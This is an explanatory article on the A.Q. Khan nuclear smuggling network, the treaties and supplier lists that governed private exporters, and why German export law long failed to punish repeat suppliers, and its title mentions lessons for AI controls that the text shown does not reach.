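# The A.Q. Khan network and the national laws that failed to stop private nuclear suppliers, with lessons for controls on AI

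## What was the A.Q. Khan network, and what did it sell?

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of suppliers, brokers and engineers who sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya between the late 1980s and 2003. Its central figure was Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021), a metallurgist who ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory and whom many Pakistanis revered as the father of their country's atomic bomb. Pakistan never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons. Many of Khan's partners, however, lived and traded in countries that had joined it, including Germany, Switzerland, South Africa, Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, traced the centrifuge equipment that Libya ordered to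 suppliers in 13 countries, including Pakistan, and listed the countries in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), its overview of the Libyan programme.

### Enrichment and export licences

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, a gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at very high speed. The heavier atoms drift outwards, and the machine draws off gas that is a little richer in the lighter ones. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands into cascades, in which each stage feeds the next. The same technology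 serves reactors and bombs, so nobody can tell a buyer's purpose from the machines alone.

A finished centrifuge is useful only for enrichment, but most of the goods needed to make one are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and weapons uses. These include metal tube, vacuum pumps, power supplies and lathes. In a public statement on his force's inquiry into the network, Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) said some suppliers did not know what they were selling, because the parts resembled ones used in oil drilling and water treatment.

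Governments control this trade mainly through export licences. The state lists sensitive goods, and anyone who wants to export one must first apply for permission, usually with an end-user certificate that names the recipient and the purpose. These controls don't cover goods missing from the list. While Pakistan was building its first enrichment plant, two Dutch companies supplied it with 6,200 unfinished tubes for centrifuge rotors, the part that spins. According to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a history written for Norway's defence research establishment, Dutch officials asked the companies not to supply the tubes but had no specific ban to invoke, and the companies delivered them.

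A catch-all control closes that gap in principle by requiring a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities tell him, that it is for use in weapons. The United States and many other countries had such a rule before the network came to light. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal group of states that agree which nuclear exports to control, decided only in May 2004 that all its members should adopt one (Albright and Hinderstein, *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, 2005).

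Even a catch-all control depends on someone knowing where the goods will end up. Transshipment, which means sending goods to their final destination through a third country, makes that harder to know. A licensing officer in Europe sees a sale to a trading company in Dubai, and a customs officer in Dubai sees crates in transit through a free zone, so each leg can look like ordinary commerce.

### From buying to selling

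The network began as a purchasing operation for Pakistan. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan, then working for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment consortium Urenco, wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, apparently with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers. Pakistan lacked the industry and scientific base to build an enrichment plant by itself, so it bought what it needed piece by piece, largely from European firms that wanted the orders. The plant, at Kahuta, became fully operational in 1984.

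Breivik and Toft report that in the mid-1980s Western intelligence services noticed Khan ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed, and could not work out why. In hindsight, he was most likely buying for resale. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* describes the result as a reversal of flow, in which the channels that had carried technology into Pakistan began to carry it out. Christopher Clary's 2005 thesis, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces the sales more specifically to one part of the Pakistani procurement network.

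Khan's motives seem to have been mixed. Albright and Hinderstein mention money, pan-Islamic feeling, hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology, and a wish to find more business for his foreign collaborators. He also had centrifuges to sell, because his laboratory was retiring its first ones. For the legal history, his collaborators matter more than his motives. Breivik and Toft point out that most of the middlemen active in the 1990s had already been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan. Several governments therefore had their names on file before Khan made his largest sale.

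### Iran and North Korea

Iran was the first major customer. A 2005 statement to the IAEA's board, listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*, confirmed that the network had offered Iran help with centrifuges in 1987. Iran has admitted buying centrifuges through an intermediary that year, and in the mid-1990s it acquired components for about 500 more, along with drawings of a more advanced model. Much of the equipment was second-hand from Pakistan and some was defective, and the Iranians resented paying full price for it. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became the network's chief organiser, told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that 500 machines of the older model could produce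 only enough weapons-grade uranium each year for about a quarter of a bomb, but they doubt that Iran could have mastered centrifuge enrichment without the network. The drawings and samples were probably more useful to Iran than the machines, because its engineers could build on them, and they have since developed at least ten models of their own.

The evidence on North Korea is weaker, and estimates of what it received vary widely. Daniel Salisbury, in *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, puts the delivery at around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment, in about the year 2000. An American intelligence source quoted by Breivik and Toft spoke of components for some 2,000 centrifuges. When Breivik and Toft wrote, North Korea still denied having any enrichment programme. In 2010 it showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a modern plant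 with about 2,000 centrifuges running, which proves that the programme existed but not how much of it came from Khan.

Some of the network's offers did not lead to sales. Khan offered Iraq centrifuges and a weapon design in late 1990. Iraqi officials suspected an American sting and asked for a sample, but by their own account received nothing. Egypt is believed to have declined an offer. Pakistani investigators concluded that an approach to Syria produced no deal, although not everyone accepts this.

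### The Libyan order

Libya had the least industry of the three customers but placed by far the largest order. It first told the IAEA that its dealings with Khan began in 1995. After members of the network gave inspectors a different account, Libya moved the date of first contact back by about a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. In January 1984 Khan offered to sell centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who judged it beyond the country's means. A second round of talks led to a deal in 1991, but a UN embargo the next year left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and took some. Contacts resumed in 1995. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older model and parts for 200 more, and in September 2000 it received two of the advanced model. It then ordered 5,000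 advanced centrifuges, and later raised the order to 10,000, with all the supporting equipment.

Each of the 10,000 centrifuges in that order had about a hundred different components, so the network had to make or buy about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) quotes an interview in which Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer who worked on the South African part of the order, and the journalist Steve Coll treated just under 24 kilograms as enough for one bomb. At that rate, ten bombs' worth is about 240 kilograms a year.

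The Los Angeles Times (2008) cited experts who use a more cautious rule of thumb, that it takes about 3,000 centrifuges running for a full year to make one bomb. By that estimate, the Libyan plant would have made only three bombs a year, which would still have given Libya an arsenal within a decade. The type of centrifuge probably explains part of the gap between the estimates, since Albright and Hinderstein's figure for the older model works out at 2,000 per bomb and Libya had ordered the better model.

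No single firm could have filled such an order, and none of the manufacturers made a whole centrifuge. The know-how came from Khan's laboratory, and intermediaries placed the manufacturing with workshops in other countries. A factory in Malaysia, whose technical consultant was the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, machined stationary aluminium parts. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies. A company near Johannesburg built the system of pipes, pumps and valves that would feed gas into the centrifuges and draw it out. That system was designed for 1,000 machines, a tenth of the number on order. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that it weighed 200 tons and that a South African official estimated its value at about $33 million. Libya also bought a complete machine shop, with equipment largely from or through Spain and Italy, to replace broken parts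 or make more of its own.

Nearly everything went through Dubai. The workshops typically sent their products there under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them and shipped them to Libya. Tahir ran the Dubai operation using his family's computer company as cover. The company had once sold air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. The Malaysian factory made four deliveries between December 2002 and August 2003, and police found no document in its files that mentioned Libya.

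Tahir also handled much of the money. Estimates of what Libya spent start at about $100 million, the figure the CIA believed. Its director, George Tenet, later wrote that he put that sum to the Libyans, who had thought the price was $200 million. The amounts were smaller further down the chain. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa, told police that he had received a $1 million commission for finding a manufacturer for the piping. A German warrant accused Gotthard Lerch, a former vacuum-technology salesman living in Switzerland, of taking $4.25 million. The Malaysian factory's whole contract came to about 13 million ringgit, then some $3.4 million. For most of these people it was a well-paid job, and Perkovich concludes from Coll's interviews that greed was the central motive. Geiges, however, said his reason was that he was three years from retirement and did not want to rock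 the boat.

Much of what is known about this division of labour comes from Tahir's statements in Malaysian custody, and he had reasons to spread the blame. He said Peter Griffin, a British businessman, had planned the machine shop. Griffin denied any dealings with Libya, and the British and Emirati investigations ended without a prosecution. Tahir also insisted that the network was loose, with no rigid hierarchy. This claim would help a man accused of running it, but it fits the other evidence fairly well, since Khan worked through friends, relatives of friends and old business contacts, many of whom dealt with one another directly. Breivik and Toft think that only a few people in each workshop knew the real purpose of the parts. This mattered a great deal in court, because both catch-all rules and criminal charges tend to depend on what an exporter knew.

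Libya never enriched any uranium. The documents it received in late 2001 or early 2002 included a nuclear weapon design, and it imported about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, whose origin the IAEA could not establish. But its shipments of advanced centrifuge parts contained thousands of casings and fittings and no rotating parts, because the South African company had tried and failed to make rotors. Albright and Hinderstein thought that, left alone, Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years. RUSI's commentary is more doubtful about networks of this kind, and notes that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates because Libya lacked the people and institutions to absorb it.

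### The seizure of the BBC China

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. The United States and its allies mostly watched it for some years, partly to learn more about Khan's contacts and partly because they wanted other things from Pakistan. They watched more than they acted until 4 October 2003, when the BBC China, a German-owned freighter sailing from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto at the request of the American and Italian authorities. The authorities removed five containers, which held wooden boxes bearing the Malaysian factory's logo. The Malaysian police later listed nine kinds of component, totalling about 25,000 pieces. The full order required a million.

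The search also missed centrifuge parts from Turkey, which stayed on board and reached Libya. Libya reported them to the IAEA and the United States. Tahir claimed that he sent another consignment of electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later and that no one stopped it. These gaps suggest that the operation depended heavily on a specific tip, as routine customs checks along the route had not found the earlier deliveries.

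The seizure had its largest effect through Libya's response. Muammar Gaddafi's government was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons programmes, and the containers let the two governments show how much they knew without revealing their informants. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear programme, and it opened its sites, records and list of suppliers to inspectors. British and American teams removed what remained of the programme in 2004.

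The disclosures led to action against the network that two decades of suspicion had not. CIA and MI6 officers had gone to the Malaysian police in November with information about Tahir, and the police questioned him at length. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, telephoned Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, to warn him that Washington would soon go public. Pakistan detained Khan, who apologised on television in February 2004 for selling nuclear technology. He was quickly pardoned but remained under house arrest. Within three months the network had lost its main customer, its organiser and its founder, and its sales organisation could hardly survive. Its documents were harder to recover. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, and it could not say how many copies there were.

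### What Pakistan's government knew

In his televised statement Khan took sole responsibility and denied that any government had authorised his actions. Musharraf's government said the same. The way Pakistan ran its nuclear programme gives this account some support. Khan's laboratory had almost unlimited funds and access to cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect its imports or exports. An aide to Musharraf, quoted by Lin, said that Khan had "a complete blank check". Benazir Bhutto, prime minister when some of the dealings with Iran took place, said that her policy forbade nuclear exports. During her first term the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, kept her out of the laboratory, saying that briefings there were for those who needed to know. In thesis passages reproduced by FAS, Clary calls the affair the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. Pakistani officials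 also said that Khan was corrupt and vain, and that most of what he passed on was knowledge, which leaves no trace at a border.

The last argument is weak because the network also moved container loads of centrifuges out of a programme that the army guarded. Two former American officials say Beg told them in 1990 and 1991 about plans to share nuclear technology with Iran. Beg has called the first account a lie. But he later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran, and said Khan had assured him the machines were out of date.

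The North Korean sales raise a similar doubt. Khan reportedly visited the country up to 13 times in the 1990s, when Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles while under great economic strain. Some analysts suspect that Pakistan traded centrifuges for the missiles, but Musharraf said it had paid with money. At an arms fair in Karachi in 2000, staff on the laboratory's stand told a reporter from the defence publisher Jane's that the government had approved everything in their brochures for export, including nuclear equipment. Pakistani intelligence said the brochures were not genuine.

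Nearly all these witnesses had something to protect. Khan gave several accounts, in which people close to Bhutto pressed him to sell or army officers approved the sales. No foreign investigator could test any of them, because Pakistan allowed only written questions to him, and by 2007 it had prosecuted nobody. Beg's admission is probably the strongest evidence, since it did him no good, but it concerns a single transfer to Iran. Breivik and Toft find it implausible that Pakistan's leaders knew nothing, and think that powerful individuals at least tacitly accepted what Khan was doing. That seems the better explanation for Iran and North Korea. The evidence is weaker for Libya, because the network deliberately had most of the parts made outside Pakistan. The workshops that made them were subject to other countries' laws, regardless of what Pakistan's generals knew.

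## What did the treaties require states to do about private suppliers?

Before the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, no worldwide rule required governments to punish private persons who exported centrifuge parts. The NPT put a condition on certain nuclear exports but let each government decide how to make its companies comply. Groups of supplier states later agreed to control lists of sensitive goods, but countries outside the groups could ignore the lists, and a member that enforced them poorly did not violate any treaty.

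### Article III.2 of the NPT

The NPT's rule on exports is a single sentence, the second paragraph of Article III, and governments later relied on its wording to defend themselves. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the sentence begins "Each State Party to the Treaty undertakes", so it binds governments. A private exporter cannot violate the NPT, and no article requires a government to pass export laws or to make a breach a crime.

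Each party to the treaty promises "not to provide" certain items. That wording fits a government selling a reactor better than a workshop secretly shipping goods, and the treaty does not specify how hard the government must try to stop the workshop.

The promise covers two kinds of goods. The first is nuclear material (uranium, thorium and plutonium). The second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing material such as enriched uranium. The network's workshops made machinery, so only the second kind could cover their products. A complete centrifuge plainly qualifies, and an aluminium casing made to fit one probably does too, but an ordinary vacuum pump does not. The treaty has no list or definition to settle the cases in between. It also leaves out equipment for developing, making or testing the weapon itself, as Blackford (2005) points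 out in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*.

The recipient must be a "non-nuclear-weapon State", which under the treaty means any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Iran and Libya both count, and so does Pakistan, despite its later tests.

The next phrase, "for peaceful purposes", limits the condition to civil trade, because other articles deal with nuclear weapons. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else build them. Article II forbids all other parties to build them, or to seek or receive help in doing so. Read literally, neither article forbids a country without nuclear weapons to help others build them. A German or Malaysian government that gave such help would have acted against the treaty's purpose, but it would have been hard to base a prosecution on that purpose alone.

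A party may supply the goods if the nuclear material involved is subject to IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and accounting. Blackford stresses that the article does not call for refusing any export, so it leaves inspectors to prevent proliferation. Article IV goes further and gives all parties a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

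Libya and Iran had both accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, so a seller could argue that supplying either one with a centrifuge met the safeguards condition. But inspectors relied heavily on what a country declared, and neither country declared its centrifuges.

### The lists that filled in the detail

Between 1971 and 1974 a group of 15 states, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, met in Vienna to agree on what "especially designed or prepared" covered. They decided that the group would be informal and its decisions would not bind its members, according to the Zangger Committee's *History*. They produced a list that became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The supplier must also obtain a promise that the material will not go into weapons, and the buyer may re-export the goods only on similar terms. Each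 member told the others, in an exchange of notes, that it would apply these rules through its own export law.

The Zangger Committee added more detail on gas centrifuges in February 1984, a month after Khan first offered the technology to Libya. But it had aimed its conditions at buyers outside the NPT, so they suited Pakistan and were much less useful against Iran and Libya, which were parties to the treaty. The committee's working paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference still treats sales to countries outside the NPT as the main concern of Article III.2 (Zangger Committee, 2026).

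India's nuclear test of 1974 led seven supplier states to form the NSG. Two of them, France and Japan, had not yet joined the NPT. The group published its first guidelines in 1978, with its own trigger list that also covered technology, such as the centrifuge designs Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The group's own history, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication of 10 May 2005 received from the Government of Sweden* (2005), describes it as inactive between 1978 and 1991. In that period Pakistan finished its enrichment plant and Khan made his first sale to Iran.

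The 1978 guidelines did not cover dual-use goods, and most members did not control them. Iraq and Pakistan could therefore buy important items for their weapons programmes from European and other industrial countries, as the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* explains. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party, had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build its own trigger-list equipment.

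In 1992 the NSG responded with a second list, which had 67 categories of dual-use items, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members agreed to refuse a sale if the goods were for a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded plant, or if there was an unacceptable risk that they would end up in one. The buyer had to state where and how it would use them. Members also agreed to tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer turned down in one country could not simply try the next. But they did not routinely share approvals, so a licensing officer could miss a pattern in purchases that other countries had allowed.

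In 1992 the NSG also began requiring buyers of trigger-list goods to have safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Iran and Libya already met this test. Two years later the members added a more useful test, which requires a supplier to be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to proliferation, whatever treaties the buyer has signed. The decision then depended on each government's judgement and the quality of its intelligence.

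All these rules took effect only through national law. In April 2002, for example, South Africa's trade minister declared the items on the NSG's dual-use list controlled goods under a 1993 act (Department of Trade and Industry, *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items*, 2002). A European Union regulation made the list binding on exporters in every member state, but each state chose its own penalties, as Bauer and Wetter told a British parliamentary committee in *Comparing sanctions and prosecutions related to export control violations in the EU*.

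The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) gave little guidance on punishment. An earlier version of its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* called for licensing procedures with "enforcement measures". The members agreed in 2004 that penalties mattered too, and a later version of the guidelines, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.7/Part 2* (2006), includes the words "penalties for violations".

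The last addition before the network's exposure was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement between a state and the IAEA that supplements the state's ordinary safeguards and is binding once the state brings it into force. Its first annex requires a government to declare certain manufacturing on its territory, including making centrifuge rotors and assembling centrifuges. Its second requires the government to report exports of trigger-list items. The protocol does not require a government to stop any of this activity. Blackford argues that these reporting duties give a government a reason to find out what its workshops are making, but he doubts that the protocol had done much to improve export controls by 2005.

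The table sets the instruments side by side, with Blackford's membership figures for 2005.

| Instrument | What it covers | What members must do | Members in 2005 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article III.2 | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment, without a list | Supply only under IAEA safeguards | 188 | Yes |
| Zangger Committee | Trigger list | Supply only under safeguards and a promise of no weapons use | 35 | No |
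| NSG, trigger list | Trigger-list items and the technology for them | Since 1992, supply only if the buyer has safeguards on all its nuclear activities | 45 | No |
| NSG, dual-use list (1992) | Goods with civil and nuclear uses | License exports and refuse risky ones | 45 | No |
| Additional Protocol | Some manufacturing, and exports of trigger-list items | Report to the IAEA | 69 with it in force | Yes, once in force |

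Pakistan belonged to none of them. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had joined the NPT but neither of the supplier groups.

### How a state could comply while a firm made centrifuge parts

Suppose a workshop in an NPT country accepts an order for several thousand aluminium casings from a trading company in Dubai. The workshop has no uranium, so IAEA inspectors, who account for nuclear material, have no reason to visit. If the government belongs to neither supplier group, its law may well not list the casings, in which case customs officers have no listed item to check the crates against. The government itself has sold nothing, and all its nuclear material is under safeguards. Malaysia's police defended their country on similar grounds in 2004.

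The Additional Protocol only narrowed this gap. By Blackford's reading, a government must report exports of casings under the second annex but need not declare their manufacture under the first. A factory could therefore make casings for years in a country with the protocol in force, and the government would not have to report them to the IAEA until they were exported. If they were exported secretly, the government would be in breach, probably without knowing it.

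Fritz Schmidt, who chaired the Zangger Committee for many years, took the stricter view that the trigger list only interprets Article III.2, so all parties to the NPT share its commitments whether or not they sit on the committee. His argument has some merit, since it would be hard to maintain that a purpose-made centrifuge part is not specially designed for enrichment. But the parties as a whole never adopted the list. At the 1990 review conference, the conference's committee on exports urged all states to adopt the Zangger requirements for sales to countries outside the treaty, which it would have had little reason to do if those requirements already bound them. The conference ended without a final declaration.

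Membership in the supplier groups did not reliably stop private suppliers either. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants*, Germany was a founder member in 1974, Switzerland joined in 1978, South Africa in 1995 and Turkey in 2000. Firms or residents of all four worked for the network. A member whose licensing office or customs service missed a shipment had fallen short of a political commitment, and the other members could not penalize it. Countries without advanced nuclear industries needed watching too. Blackford quotes the export-control specialist Carlton Thorne, who thought any country with a machine-tool shop could supply parts on the trigger list.

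### Did the controls partly work?

Blackford nevertheless argues that the controls were at least partly successful. If they had not worked at all, Iran and Libya might have bought enrichment equipment from established suppliers and never needed Khan. He adds that the traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. He places most of the problems "at the margins", among new supplier countries, members that enforced the rules poorly and secret networks, but he thinks these problems are serious enough to undermine the whole system.

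The terms Khan's customers accepted support this view. Iran paid full price for second-hand machines, which a government would hardly have done if it could have ordered a working plant from an experienced manufacturer.

Secrecy also explains some of this. Blackford himself thinks that Iran and Libya went to the network largely to hide their plants from the IAEA. An open purchase would have brought inspectors, so even a willing European seller would not have met their needs. To that extent, safeguards deserve the credit rather than refused licences. The NSG's own account, which the IAEA circulated, supports this view. It reports that suppliers had refused controlled items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The count of refusals probably understates the effect of the controls, because officials often talked exporters out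 of applying and nobody counted those cases.

Pakistan's purchases for its own plant and Iran's first deal with the network both came years before the NSG had a dual-use list, so the list could not have hindered either. The controls were also not the only reason Libya failed. Other causes included a UN embargo and a shortage of engineers.

The argument therefore holds for complete plants but is much weaker for parts. Supplier governments had largely stopped selling plants, which pushed Iran and Libya towards worse and slower sources. But a buyer could still collect the parts if someone supplied the designs and organised the orders, as Khan did. He did not have to rely on countries outside the system. Much of Libya's machine-shop equipment came from or through Spain and Italy, both long-standing NSG members, so Blackford's "margins" included some of the countries that had written the rules.

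### Six questions about national law

The treaties left enforcement to governments, so what happened to a supplier depended on the law of the country where he worked. These laws differed mainly on six questions.

1. Is the item listed? If so, the exporter needs a licence regardless of what he knows about the buyer. In 2003 a consignment of aluminium tubing for North Korea was weaker than the grade on the NSG's dual-use list, so the list did not cover it.

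2. Is there a catch-all? Germany used one to stop the North Korean tubing, because it had concluded that the tubes would become centrifuge casings. A country without good intelligence would have had no reason to object.

3. Does the law reach brokering, transit and acts abroad? A businessman in Dubai who arranges for a Malaysian factory to supply Libya exports nothing from his own country, so an ordinary export law may not touch him. EU-wide controls did not yet cover brokering or transit when Bauer and Wetter wrote, although a revision was under discussion.

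4. What knowledge or intent must the prosecutor prove? A machinist who believed he was making parts for water treatment is innocent under a law that punishes only deliberate breaches, but may be guilty under one that asks whether he had reason to suspect. About a third of EU states treated only intentional violations as crimes. Britain, by contrast, could confiscate illegally exported goods whatever the exporter knew.

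5. What is the maximum penalty? Within the EU it ranged from 12 months in prison in Ireland to 15 years in Germany. Courts could stay far below the maximum. In 2005 a London court convicted Saroosh Homayouni on 12 counts of knowingly exporting aircraft parts to Iran without a licence, and gave him a suspended sentence of 18 months.

6. Who would detect the breach? Asher Karni, a dealer in South Africa, allegedly asked a French firm for electrical switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, and learned that a sale to Pakistan needed a licence. He then went to an American company and named South Africa as the destination, which needed none. The French inquiry could have warned the Americans, but Blackford found that governments had no system for passing on such informal refusals. They were no better at following goods after delivery, and as late as 2000 only the United States regularly checked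 where licensed exports had ended up.

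## Why did German law fail to stop or deter repeat exporters?

A small circle of German engineers and traders supplied Pakistan from the late 1970s, and one of them, Gotthard Lerch, later worked on Libya's order. Until about 1990 they risked little under German law, even though Germany had helped to found the NSG. The maximum sentence for even the gravest proliferation offence was three years, the law covered only listed goods, and officials were slow to act even when allied governments gave them names. After a series of scandals, Germany rewrote the law and its courts began to send more exporters to prison. By 2007 its maximum sentence for export offences was the highest in the European Union. The new law worked fairly well when the goods or telephone calls passed through Germany, but much less well against Lerch, because most of the evidence was abroad.

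### The old foreign-trade law

German law allows firms to export freely unless the state restricts it. A firm that meets the conditions for a permit can go to court to get one, as the defence lawyer Michael Rietz explained in a talk (Rietz 2002, in *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium*). In the 1970s and 1980s, the restrictions on nuclear technology applied only to listed goods. The fullest account of what followed is *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen* (Ricke 2012), a study for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt that relies largely on criminal judgments.

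German law also did not require a licence for some sales. In 1979 the magazine Der Spiegel reported that Ernst Piffl's firm near Stuttgart, Team Industries, had sold Pakistan 31 electrical units for its enrichment plant for about 2.15 million marks. A British company had made the units, and they were flown directly from London to Rawalpindi. Because the units never entered Germany, the sale counted as transit trade, which needed no licence, so Piffl had committed no offence.

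Even for listed goods, the checks were weak. Rietz recalls that the licensing office once handled around 100,000 applications a year with about 85 staff, or more than 1,100 per employee. Customs officers usually lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a sensitive machine. Auditors could visit a company, but they had no right to search it and depended on the papers it chose to show them. In 1989 they carried out about 450 audits, although tens of thousands of German firms traded abroad.

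### Albrecht Migule's factory

Ricke considers the most important unlicensed export to Pakistan to be that of Albrecht Migule, a merchant in Freiburg. In 1976 and 1977 Migule signed three contracts, worth about 15 million marks in all, for plants that together produced uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. He sent the plants in 62 deliveries between May 1977 and April 1980, with papers that described them as equipment for a chemical factory. Customs cleared every delivery and lent him a warehouse. The goods needed a licence and Migule knew it, so a gap in the list of controlled goods does not explain the failure.

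In the spring of 1979, American intelligence found employees of two German firms at the site in Pakistan. Washington told Bonn, but did not name the firms until June 1980, two months after the last delivery. Britain sent the same information in July. In September, an official at the economics ministry noted that the licensing office had no record of Migule's company, since it had never applied for a licence. The ministry saw no reason to look further, even though failing to apply was the offence.

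After more details arrived from London, the ministry ordered an audit, and the regional finance office opened proceedings for an administrative fine. The office did not inform the public prosecutor until the magazine Stern published the story in the summer of 1981. In March 1985 the Freiburg court gave Migule a suspended sentence of eight months and ordered him to pay 30,000 marks, about 0.2 per cent of the value of his contracts. Heinz Mebus, an engineer who had run the project for him and had known Khan since their student days in Berlin, faced no proceedings.

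The old law was weak, but officials barely tried to use it in this case. The court imposed less than a quarter of the three-year maximum sentence, so that limit does not explain the result. A faster response in 1980 would still have come too late to stop the plant.

### Heilingbrunner and Lerch

Otto Heilingbrunner and Gotthard Lerch were managers at Leybold-Heraeus, a leading maker of vacuum pumps. The company supplied Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, and Lerch handled those deliveries. According to Urenco documents cited by Ricke, the two men took Pakistani orders for equipment that feeds gas into an enrichment plant and collects it afterwards. They had a Swiss metalworks build the equipment, then sent it to Pakistan through France.

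German ministries agreed in September 1986 to seek a criminal case and to ask Switzerland for help, but they did not order a search until April 1987. By then the journalist Egmont Koch had told customs investigators what he knew, and the ministries expected his article in Stern on 28 April. Investigators searched the company's offices and Heilingbrunner's home on 27 April.

Switzerland refused legal assistance for the export offence, so the Cologne prosecutors could not charge it. They turned to a substitute offence, an ordinary crime charged when export law does not cover the conduct or the export offence is too hard to prove. They charged the two men under the law against unfair competition, which protects business secrets. This required proof that the men had taken technical documents to Switzerland without permission and for their own benefit, rather than proof that equipment had gone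 to Pakistan without a licence. In April 1992 the Cologne court found that the evidence did not establish this with enough certainty, and acquitted both.

### What Rabta and Iraq changed

By then the law had already begun to change because of several scandals. The German businessman Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen had been the general contractor for a poison-gas factory at Rabta in Libya. Irregularities in the nuclear industry around Hanau led to a parliamentary inquiry in 1988. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered extensive deliveries by German companies.

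One of the Hanau cases shows how confused the old system was. Rudolf Ortmayer, a manager at NTG, sold Pakistan equipment for making reactor fuel, as well as tritium, a radioactive gas that can increase the power of a nuclear weapon. A licensing official had told him that he could not count on a permit for one metal, and that nobody could tell by looking at it that it wasn't stainless steel. The case began only because NTG's company doctor reported him. The court left out 23 shipments of the metal because judges elsewhere had questioned whether the government had validly amended its export list before 1987. Ministers had approved those amendments by not objecting to a circulated draft, rather than by a cabinet vote. The court still sentenced Ortmayer to five years in October 1990, on charges that included violating the War Weapons Control Act, a separate law that covered tritium.

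Ricke also repeats a claim by Koch and a fellow journalist that NTG had sent Khan's laboratory 130 tonnes of aluminium for centrifuge casings. The judgment does not mention the aluminium, probably because the export list did not include aluminium blocks at the time and Germany had no rule yet for unlisted goods.

Germany tightened its law in 1990 and again in 1992. The maximum prison sentence rose to five years, or 15 in especially serious cases. An exporter could also lose the entire proceeds of an illegal sale, not only the profit, a penalty that Rietz thought could ruin a small company. Germany also adopted a catch-all control, which an EU regulation later took over. From 1992, the customs criminal office in Cologne could tap telephones and open mail if there were grounds to suspect that someone was planning a serious export offence and three judges agreed. By 2002, the licensing office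 had four times its earlier staff and a quarter of its earlier applications, or roughly 75 for each employee.

The changes did little for cases already in progress. Rietz says many of the proceedings over Iraq ended without a conviction or with minor penalties because the law had been weak at the time of the deliveries. He also says local courts struggled even to find the current version of the rules, and admits he used this to negotiate mild sentences for his clients. Germany has kept tightening the law. In January 2026, parliament made crimes of many breaches that had been administrative offences, according to PwC Deutschland's *Germany* (2026).

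### Mebus's sons-in-law

In October 1992, after another foreign tip about Mebus, customs investigators applied to tap his telephone and that of his son-in-law Martin S., who by then ran the business. Mebus died that December without having faced trial, some 15 years after his work with Migule. The taps revealed planned and completed exports to Khan's laboratory, including more than 9,000 magnets for centrifuges. Prosecutors dropped from the case the exports made before 1992, when Martin S. had not yet been fully responsible for the firm. In 1997 a Nuremberg court gave him a two-year suspended sentence, but the investigation had at least closed down the business.

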